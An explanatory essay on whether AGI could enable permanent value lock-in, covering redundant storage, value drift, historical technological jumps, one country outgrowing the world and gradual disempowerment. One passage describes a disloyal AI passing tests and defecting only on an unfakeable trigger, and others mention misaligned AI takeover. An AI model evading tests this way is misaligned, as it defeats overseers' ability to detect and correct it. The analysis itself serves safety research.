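A stored mind would be a very large digital file, so preserving it means stopping small errors from building up. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the version that most of them share.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a chance of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the chance is about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority roughly thirty times less likely.

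Ordinary computer hardware greatly improves these figures. Suppose random faults change about 15 in every trillion stored bits each day. Any given bit would almost certainly change within a billion years. But if a computer kept five copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day, a file of a million gigabytes would have only about a 0.01% chance of containing any error after a billion years. Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites would protect against fires and earthquakes, and would take 25 times the original storage.

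Error-correcting codes can give the same protection as simple copying with much less storage. Redundancy also works for computation, since several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The amount of redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much as one of a million.

All of this depends on errors in different copies being independent. If a meteor hits a computer, it destroys every copy inside. More generally, if there is a 0.1% chance that a single event will corrupt all the copies, the majority will be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies there are. Storing the copies far apart prevents most such events from affecting all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

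Keeping copies far apart does not protect them from a flaw in the original. Comparing two copies of the London Bible of 1631 would not have revealed the missing "not", because both lacked it. AI systems copied from one original would likewise share its weaknesses, so a hacker who found a way into one might get into the rest.

Natural disasters are a further test of the one-in-ten-million standard. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or about one in a million per year. That is ten times higher than the standard allows. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters.

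Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that most of these dangers are specific to living things. The pathogens that cause pandemics don't infect computers. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. An AI civilisation could survive several dark years on nuclear power or stored fuel. An asteroid large enough to melt the Earth's surface would destroy the machines too, but such impacts are far rarer than impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

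### Why perfect storage is not enough

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from changing its own goals. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep changing in some ways, by learning new facts and finding better methods for its job.

Whether an AGI's values would change as it learns depends on how it is built. If its goals were in a separate part of the system that learning never changed, preserving them would be fairly simple. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if AGI is similar, it will be hard to rule out occasional value drift.

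They are fairly optimistic that AI systems' goals would change less often than people's values do. Human values change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave out many of these causes.

Interpretation is a harder problem, because most goals refer to concepts that can change. Suppose founders tell an AI system to protect every person, and ten thousand years later somebody makes a million temporary copies of one mind. The system has to decide how many people there are, and the founders' instructions may not contain the answer. If a question this important came up once a year, disastrous answers would have to be limited to about one every ten million years.

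The three of them suggest several ways for an institution to prevent drift, each of which has a cost.

The first way to prevent drift is to consult reset copies of the original mind. When a difficult question arises, the institution starts up a copy and tells it only what it needs to know. After ten thousand years that might be a great deal, and whoever summarised it could influence the verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving several copies the same evidence in different orders and letting them discuss it, though they accept that this might not remove all the arbitrariness.

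An earlier version of a mind might also be a poor judge of a later one, because many good decisions sound terrible in a short summary. If the earlier version can veto whatever shocks it, it will block sound conclusions that it doesn't yet understand, but if it usually defers, it will let real drift through. The bishops who condemned lending at interest in 1179 would probably say that today's Church has drifted. A modern theologian might call the same change learning, and storing more information can't settle which of them is right.

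Resetting also raises practical and moral problems. Some jobs require long experience, so the institution couldn't very often reset the systems that did them, and other systems would have to supervise them. If AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, repeatedly resetting and testing them might be a serious wrong. The three of them admit that an institution run this way could be a moral catastrophe.

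Another option is majority judgement, in which many AI systems with slightly different experiences consider the same question separately and then vote. This would correct drift that was effectively random, though every decision would take many times more computation. It wouldn't help if the same argument misled most of the systems. That is quite likely when they all began as copies of one mind, because their errors would be much less independent than those of faulty memory chips.

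The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies. A disloyal system might behave well in tests and wait to misbehave until it saw something the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a certain enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Testers could guard against this by examining the system's internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI transparent enough for this.

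The most reliable remedy is to halt inquiry. If an argument tends to change the systems' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it. It could stop all progress in philosophy, or in the extreme case all technological progress, to prevent situations its founders hadn't considered. The Catholic Church's *Index* failed largely because printers in neighbouring territories ignored it, a problem a world government wouldn't face because it would govern every territory.

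Halting inquiry would make it very hard to correct the founders' mistakes. Halting it too early could also leave a civilisation unable to escape the Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one or two billion years as the sun changes.

Formation Research agrees that digital systems could preserve values almost perfectly, but proposes using their digital nature to break a lock-in. Designers could make a system stop working after a set time, or restart it regularly so that it had to establish its control again. The group concedes that this would fail if the system could change its own design. A restart also protects the original values if the institution controls it, but gives other people a chance to replace them if the institution can't prevent it.

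### Changing what people want

An institution would be much easier to preserve if nobody wanted to change it. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers. He thinks parents might eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. As Lewis saw, nobody would have to force people made this way to stay on course.

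MacAskill thinks the usual picture of a future dictatorship, in which people secretly hate the regime, is probably wrong. A regime certain that its subjects would never rebel would not need to watch them.

Design could also preserve values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If American parents in 1900 could have made sure that their children shared their views about women and work, the large rise in women's employment might not have happened. But parents disagree with each other, so if they all copied their own values into their children, they would preserve the existing range of opinion rather than a single view.

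Long-lived people might also fix their own values. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to be permanently certain that his religion is true. A political extremist might make his support for his party permanent to prove his loyalty. Milder changes could also last if they included a desire to keep them. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would be unlikely to reverse the choice.

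Changes of this kind could build up even if few people made them, because nobody could undo them. If nobody died and 1% of the people with open minds permanently closed them each century, half the population would have done so after about 7,000 years. That pace depends entirely on the assumed 1%, though, and the real figure could be close to zero if most people found the idea repellent.

### Dividing up space

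MacAskill's remaining mechanism depends on defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. It doesn't require a world government or any change in people's values. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers developed better weapons. But if defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, attackers would have no better weapons left to develop, and existing borders could last indefinitely.

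MacAskill thinks lasting lock-in could plausibly happen once people have settled other star systems. How they first divided the systems would then matter enormously. The most powerful groups at the time would keep nearly everything if each system belonged to whoever reached it first, and the richest buyers would keep nearly everything if a government auctioned the systems. Owners could trade later, but their final holdings would still depend heavily on their initial ones.

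He also thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AGI. A few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each craft would carry an AI system and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival and then wait for further instructions.

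The settlements would be too far apart to govern from one centre. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't think this would undermine lock-in, because each expedition could carry an identical copy of the original goals and an agreed method for settling disputes if two expeditions later met.

Defence dominance is the most speculative part of MacAskill's case. We have no experience of war between stars, and he says only what would follow if defenders had a strong advantage. Secure borders would also deal with only one of the four causes of instability, since the owners of a star system could still die, change their minds or face a rebellion at home. The division of resources would last by default, but the values of the people who held them would need separate protection.

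### How confident are they?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about some parts of their argument than others.

| Claim | How confident Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are |
|---|---|
| It will be possible to preserve complex goals without losing information | The argument seems solid |
| A dominant institution could protect itself from disasters and opponents | The argument seems solid, except against alien civilisations |
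| AI systems could pursue the goals faithfully for a very long time | Somewhat less certain |
| A civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years | Especially confident, because it could simply stagnate |
| A civilisation could be stable for trillions of years | More likely than not, leaving out aliens, and at least 20% on a more cautious reading |

The claim about faithful AI systems is the weakest. The three of them know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Failing to find objections falls far short of showing that the hazard rate is below one in ten million a year.

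Testers could run the same machine repeatedly in simulated worlds, which would give them a kind of evidence that no past institution could provide. To be 95% confident that its annual failure rate was below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million simulated years without a failure. This might be possible with enough computers. But the simulations would contain only the surprises that the testers could think of, and a test of many short runs would miss any drift that took ten thousand years to appear.

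The argument also assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which means building AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires only an easier version, in which the systems are no more capable than humans and their values are only close to those of their makers. The systems could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any competitors. If nobody solves even this version, the three researchers expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, rather than human history to carry on as before.

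They argue only that lasting stability is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would choose it. It might take much less effort than they describe, and an institution could build it in stages. They think the world's values might even settle by default if people stopped ageing, major inventions stopped, and AI systems could easily take on any goal and pursue it equally well.

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, and fairly likely that some people will try to control the future once they can. His evidence is that rulers have often tried to destroy competing beliefs. In 1209, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

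This is good evidence of what some rulers would like to do, but it doesn't show that they could make the result last. In 1517, less than two centuries after the last Cathars, the papacy faced Luther, whose supporters by then had the printing press.

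## Does it matter whether the change is sudden?

Many writers who take lock-in seriously expect the crucial period to be short. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks AGI could bring most of the relevant technologies within years or decades, so a future that had seemed open might suddenly look settled. If the argument for lock-in depends on the change being this fast, people who expect AI to develop slowly have much less reason to worry.

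A change can be sudden because a technology jumps far ahead of its earlier trend, or because it improves smoothly but very fast. The historical evidence is mostly about jumps.

### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best machine of some kind scored 600 five years ago, scores had been rising by 2 points a year, and a new machine scores 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 points would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the new machine is 95 years early.

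The researchers checked 38 trends, including ship size, the price of books and the strength of explosives. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. But many records were so short or noisy that it was hard to say what the old trend had been. The researchers judged only 14 of the 39 to be clear breaks with the past, and ten events accounted for all 14. They had also picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Neither of the two AI trends they checked, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

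The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor. Some of these hardly mattered. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The first cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month.

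Printing is not on the list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* does report jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, but the figures it uses are fifty or a hundred years apart, and the same method gives a jump of 161 years in the year 900. English book prices fell sharply after Gutenberg. They seem to have fallen about as sharply in the fourteenth century, perhaps because paper replaced parchment, though the data include only 32 prices from before 1450.

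The press had a clearer effect on the rate of growth. Book production in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and after the press it doubled every 43, which means growing fivefold over a century instead of twofold. Grace noticed that changes of pace and jumps often go together. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

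Steady improvement can also have a sudden result when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther almost every year, but none crossed the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Similarly, if machines gradually took over the work of a police force, a ruler might still need human officers to cooperate until machines could do the last essential job. The ruler's dependence on those officers might then end suddenly.

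Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether a jump gives the leader lasting control. Before 1945, the best explosives had become about four times as powerful in a thousand years. The first atomic bombs were roughly 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design obtained through spies.

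So even a huge jump in military technology doesn't necessarily produce lasting dominance. The leader also has to want to use its advantage and has to stop others from copying it. But four years might be long enough if the new technology greatly sped up the next advance.

### How a small lead can grow

Suppose two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, and one starts out 11% ahead. However long they grow, it will stay 11% ahead.

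This changes if growth speeds up as a country becomes more capable. Let the leader's capability be 1/(4.5 − t) and the follower's be 1/(5 − t), where t is time in years.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

The follower is always exactly six months behind, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so much more happens in the later six months than in the earlier ones. Neither country ever makes a jump, and someone who looked only at the first two years might not notice anything unusual.

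These formulas can't hold for long, because they give the leader infinite capability at year 4.5. If each country's growth stops when its capability reaches 10, the leader gets there at year 4.4 and the follower at year 4.9, after which they are equal again. Accelerating growth therefore gives the leader a brief period of dominance, which it has to use if it wants the dominance to last.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies a formula of this kind to national economies. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth accelerate because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce still more output. The leading economy might eventually produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

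Trade makes this harder to achieve. Trading countries benefit from each other's growth, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. If the United States stopped trading while it had a quarter of world output, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance would have to start with more than half of world output. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter would be twice the world's output.

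No country could easily make everything it needs. Computer chips, for example, depend on specialised firms in many places. But if an end to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes copying more seriously, because followers can imitate what a leader has to discover. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. Foreign engineers could also take apart any robot they bought. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and since most of the world's factories are outside the United States, foreign firms would make much of the new machinery.

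He tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A democracy might not want to do this, since it would make its own people poorer in the short run and shut out friendly countries. He thinks an alliance might do it to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do it after seizing power in the leading country.

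On LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argued that copying would become much harder once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because no human would then have the key knowledge to leak. This would rule out the kind of spying that helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but it wouldn't stop a rival from learning a good deal by studying the products.

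Members of an alliance also have reason to distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the group together, and that the problem wouldn't arise for a single country whose government could stop its regions from breaking away.

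A leader could make its position last by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, its rivals would have only a tenth of the resources between them, even if they later matched its technology. Davidson is unsure whether other countries would let this happen, and he deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would go to war to stop it.

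If he is right, the leader doesn't automatically gain control through fast growth. Somebody has to decide to restrict trade, guard the technology or claim the resources, and could decide not to. Early printers never had that choice, because a rival shop could catch up with them in a few years.

### Less time to correct mistakes

Fast change also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose a legislature takes five years to notice a flaw in an important law and try to fix it, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. In a century it gets twenty attempts, and the chance that they all fail is less than one in a thousand. If it has only five years, it gets one attempt, which has a 70% chance of failing.

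Parliament had a century to revise its laws on child labour in the mills. AI might speed up such revisions, since lawmakers with very capable advisers could spot a problem in days. But they would still have to agree on what to do about it, and voters might not make up their minds any faster than they do now.

A hasty mistake might not last, because later changes could undo it. MacAskill explains why some mistakes could persist. Rapid progress could produce cheap biological weapons, or new ideologies persuasive enough to threaten the existing order. Governments would then have strong reasons to introduce measures such as widespread surveillance, which would also help them stay in power.

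Measures of this sort often outlive the emergency. Robert Peel reintroduced income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Britain still has it. But a later Parliament could abolish income tax. A surveillance system is harder to abolish if the government can use it against the people who want it gone.

### Several technologies at once

Since a ruler needs protection from every major cause of instability, the time between the stabilising technologies matters. Suppose four causes each have a 0.1% chance per year of ending a regime, and four inventions each remove a different one. A regime that has the first invention has about a 17% chance of surviving until the fourth if the inventions come 300 years apart, and about a 97% chance if they come five years apart.

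A slower pace would not rule out lock-in. The first regime would probably fall, but whichever regime was in power when the last invention arrived could use all four inventions. So the pace may affect who gets to lock something in more than whether anyone does. The people in power when AGI arrives have the most influence if change is fast, but if it is slow they have very little and later generations have a great deal.

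MacAskill thinks the combination would also affect motives. A ruler who expects to die in twenty years needs an ideological reason to care who governs in two hundred, but one who expects to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason.

### Getting there by stages

A regime might not need all this protection at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself very likely to survive for ten years. It uses that time to find ways of surviving another 20, then uses those 20 years to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The regime's aims could also expand, from staying in power to making particular laws permanent.

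Seventeen stages of this kind would last about 1.3 million years. If each had a 5% risk of failure, the regime would have a 42% chance of getting through all of them. If the risk at each stage were 20%, that chance would fall to about 2%. By contrast, a regime that faced a 5% risk every ten years would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years.

The regime must also keep doubling its period of safety without taking on more risk, and it isn't clear that any regime could. Arbesman found that an empire's age made no difference to its risk of collapse. If empires had been able to turn each secure period into a longer one, older empires would have been safer.

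MacAskill could fairly reply that emperors had no way to stop ageing or replace their soldiers with machines. He expects AGI within a few decades, and a regime that lasted until then might be able to use it to stay in power much longer. He therefore thinks a regime can probably already reach escape velocity. If so, the point of no return could pass on an ordinary day, before anyone has invented the technologies that make the lock-in permanent.

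### Losing influence gradually

A regime that reaches escape velocity does so deliberately, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without anyone trying to take it, and without any jump in what AI can do.

They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies try to please consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. Voting, strikes and boycotts also help, but they too depend on people having something governments and companies need.

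Now suppose AI systems gradually become better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a profession, which would make using AI even more attractive. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

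Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable for a long time, living on shares or state benefits while they had less and less say in what the economy produced. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

The process they describe resembles the spread of farming, in which dependence and competition prevented a return to foraging without anyone deciding that they should. But farming states still needed farmers, and even very cruel governments have needed people to work and fight for them. This has limited how badly they could treat everyone without losing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit for the first time.

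One objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and resist. One reply is that companies would use their growing profits to sway politics and public opinion, so each loss of influence would make the next harder to prevent.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds this account too one-sided. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, and describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to form movements, fight over how to use AI and sometimes reverse course. This criticism seems partly unfair, because they do explain why resistance might fail. But it is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth or end the same way everywhere.

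Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social change before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. So politics could change suddenly even if the technology develops gradually. He uses historical cases like this to show what could happen, and doesn't claim that AI will follow any of them exactly.

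### Could chatbots narrow what people believe?

Beliefs could also become fixed gradually. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) warns of a loop in which developers train chatbots on what people write, people adopt some of the chatbots' opinions, and developers train the next version on what those people write. People may treat a chatbot as an independent source when it is partly repeating their own views, and so count the same evidence twice.

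In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate a quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and consults a single AI adviser, which learns from everyone's estimates. Suppose there are N − 1 people, the adviser gives weight λ₁ to each person's reported belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the adviser's. Each time old evidence passes from the people to the adviser and back, its influence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

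If this factor is 0.9, the echoes of old evidence fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, the echoes grow until, after fifty times round the loop, old evidence has more than a hundred times its original influence and new measurements can't outweigh it. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will fail to settle on exactly the right value. It might still settle on one that is very close. They also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, and that fact-checking would work against the loop.

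They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on topics from an internet forum. Another copy played an expert, which read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, two opposing camps merged into one tight cluster within 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert, and the copies saw no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

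In the most useful part of their study, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. The variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

They also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

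People might have started using the site for different things, and less varied messages are very different from permanently fixed beliefs. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials. At most, the study suggests that developers could unintentionally reduce the range of opinion without any sudden advance in AI.

### Would a slow change leave us any influence?

So lock-in doesn't seem to require a sudden change, or even a particularly fast one. But people today may have little say in a very slow change, as Garfinkel argues in reply to the gradual scenarios. If humans hand over control to AI during the next thousand years, he thinks people alive now will have little influence over how it goes. Someone in 1026 who wanted to improve the effects of printing in Europe would not have known where to begin.

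His reply is much weaker if the handover takes thirty years, because some of the people who made the early decisions would still be in office at the end and could see where those decisions were leading. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI keeps improving and people keep adopting it, so their gradual scenarios could happen at either pace. How much influence people have today therefore depends more on how long the whole process takes than on whether there is a sudden jump.

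### How fast is AI changing now?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change from AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually. They argue that after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products and people have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories.

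Even if people adopt AI slowly, the systems may improve quickly. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had inflated some recent results by up to a fifth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many tests had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

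A six-month lead becomes overwhelming only if each doubling takes less time than the last, and neither measurement shows that. Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since it sped up in 2024. So far this looks more like book production after Gutenberg, when one growth rate gave way to a faster one. But METR considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, which the best systems can now do, so its measurement could easily miss a further acceleration. And if AI systems take over most AI research, they will create a feedback loop much like the one in Davidson's argument.

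## Why might later generations still be able to change course?

If advances in AI do speed up further AI research, one country or company could gain a commanding lead within a few years. It and its successors would then have to keep that lead for thousands or millions of years. There are several reasons to doubt that anyone could do this, some much stronger than others.

### Everything has changed so far

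The simplest reason to doubt lasting lock-in is that later generations transformed or abandoned the orders of the pharaohs, Roman emperors and medieval popes, even though many people had expected each to last. It isn't obvious why the builders of the next order would be better at making it last.

How much this argument proves depends on how far ahead we look. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a run of identical results should lead us to expect if we start out knowing nothing about the odds. After n centuries that all brought major change, the chance that the next m centuries will all do so too is

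(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Past change is a much better guide to the next hundred years than to the next million. Written history covers about 50 centuries. If all of them brought major change, the chance that the next one will is 51/52, or 98%. The chance that all of the next 50 will is only about 50%, and for the next 10,000 it is about 0.5%. These figures are only illustrative, because centuries aren't independent of one another and a single century without major change wouldn't amount to lock-in.

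Ways of life also changed more slowly in the distant past. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years. This shows that a way of life can stay roughly the same for a very long time, but it isn't a precedent for deliberate control, because the toolmakers probably never thought of preserving a tradition for that long.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies to this argument by comparing history to a roulette wheel. He adds the example of a ball rolling over hilly ground, which changes speed and direction many times but eventually comes to rest in a valley. Both examples show that a long period of turbulence can end, but they don't show that history is turbulent in the same way. A roulette wheel stops because the croupier spins it only once and friction then slows it down. The Earth's weather has stayed turbulent for billions of years because the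 sun keeps supplying energy.

Whether later generations can change course depends on whether something will keep driving social change, and the roulette wheel analogy gives no evidence about that. MacAskill's better argument is that AGI could remove the main causes of change, such as ageing and rebellion. This argument depends entirely on whether AGI could do so. If it could, past failures to lock in a society's course would be weak evidence about the future.

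Another cause of change Karnofsky mentions is that most governments today want to improve their societies, so they don't want to freeze them. He thinks this desire might weaken as technology advances, since there could be less left to improve. That seems doubtful, because Norwegians are far richer than they were in 1900 and still vote for parties that promise change.

### Could a society stay open forever?

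A sceptic could accept that permanent regimes will become possible but argue that most societies won't want one. Karnofsky answers that somebody will eventually establish one, because an open society has to stay open forever, while a society that favours lock-in might need only a few years to achieve it.

In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. If the chance of entering it is 0.1% each year, the chance of having entered it after t years is 1 − 0.999^t, which is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000.

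The chance of lock-in is under 10% in the first century, so the argument gives us much more reason to expect lock-in eventually than soon. It also assumes that the yearly chance never falls. Suppose people get better at protecting their freedom to change, so that the yearly chance is 0.1% for the first thousand years, 0.05% for the next thousand, and keeps halving every thousand years. The society then has about a 14% chance of staying open forever.

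A more important assumption is that a society can never leave a stable period. If a stable society has some chance each year of becoming open again, it will alternate between stability and openness. In the table, the chance of entering a stable period stays at 0.1% a year while the chance of leaving varies.

| Yearly chance of leaving | Share of time in stable periods | Average length of a stable period | Stable periods in a million years |
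|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 years | about 500 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 10,000 years | about 90 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 100,000 years | about 10 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1 million years | about 1 |

If a society had a 0.01% chance each year of leaving a stable order, a visitor who arrived at a random moment would probably find it stable and might think lock-in had already happened. But over a million years, about 90 different orders would hold power, each for only about 1% of the time. Unless later orders inherited something from the first, its founders would have had very little control over the whole period. A future can therefore be stable almost all of the time without giving anyone lasting influence.

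Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, thinks civilisation may never achieve lasting stability. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he says that agents with goals will have strong reasons to prevent those goals from drifting, but that this looks very hard in chaotic systems. Even if a civilisation succeeds, he says, its values may already have drifted a long way from those of people today.

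Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the two weakest points in his "most important century" series, which argues that advanced AI could make this century the most consequential in history. He admits that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. He relied partly on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later developed the case at length with Finnveden and Shulman.

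He thinks most of his argument survives without lock-in. This century might still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world run by AI or by digital people (minds that run on computers), even if billions of unpredictable years followed. The century would then be important, as Gutenberg's was, but no one alive now would have a foreseeable influence over the far future.

### Rivals who refuse to stand still

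Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change most likely to last. New technology could end ageing or help a government control its own citizens, but it would also give neighbouring governments better weapons.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) distinguishes two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and impose its values forever, or competition could continue until the values best suited to winning became the most common. He thinks MacAskill confuses the two and makes a takeover sound much easier than it would be.

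Immortality alone would not produce a takeover. Hanson writes that people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. He also doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it also changes and gradually stops working well. One reader commented on Hanson's post that firms do age, because founders leave and success makes people complacent.

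These examples are good evidence against the view that long life is enough for lasting lock-in. They are weaker evidence against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who propose keeping copies of the original mind and checking later versions against them, which no firm or city has ever been able to do.

Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument for lock-in depends on some power taking over the world. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book might lead to this, in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers it unlikely. Davidson's later essay suggests that one country or alliance could instead outgrow everybody else. But the leader would have to make an unusual effort to stop others from copying it, so Hanson's doubts about a takeover still have some force.

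Another objection is that a society with frozen values would lose to societies that could adapt. Part of this objection rests on confusing values with methods. Chess programs have had the same goal, winning, since the 1950s, yet they now play far better. A regime could likewise keep its aims fixed while adopting every useful invention.

Some aims slow a society's growth, though. Suppose one society grows by 2% a year, while another spends more on its people's comfort and grows by 1.8%. If both kept up those rates, the faster one would gain a sevenfold advantage in a thousand years. The slower one might have to give up some of its aims to survive, unless it could defend itself with few resources or there was nothing left to expand into.

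Continued competition might not let later generations choose their own course. Karnofsky thinks it could favour the most aggressive beings, and he takes an earlier criticism on Hanson's blog to imply that the population would grow until nearly everyone had to work constantly to survive. Many rulers might come and go in such a world while people had no more chance of an easier life than farmers in a crowded valley had of returning to foraging.

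Competition might also end without a leader outgrowing its rivals. Karnofsky suggests that the major powers could divide the galaxy by treaty, or that settlements could be much easier to defend than to attack. Even if attacks were possible, all sides might avoid them for fear of a wider war. Deterrence has partly worked between nuclear powers since 1949, but a peace based on fear would have to last for a very long time.

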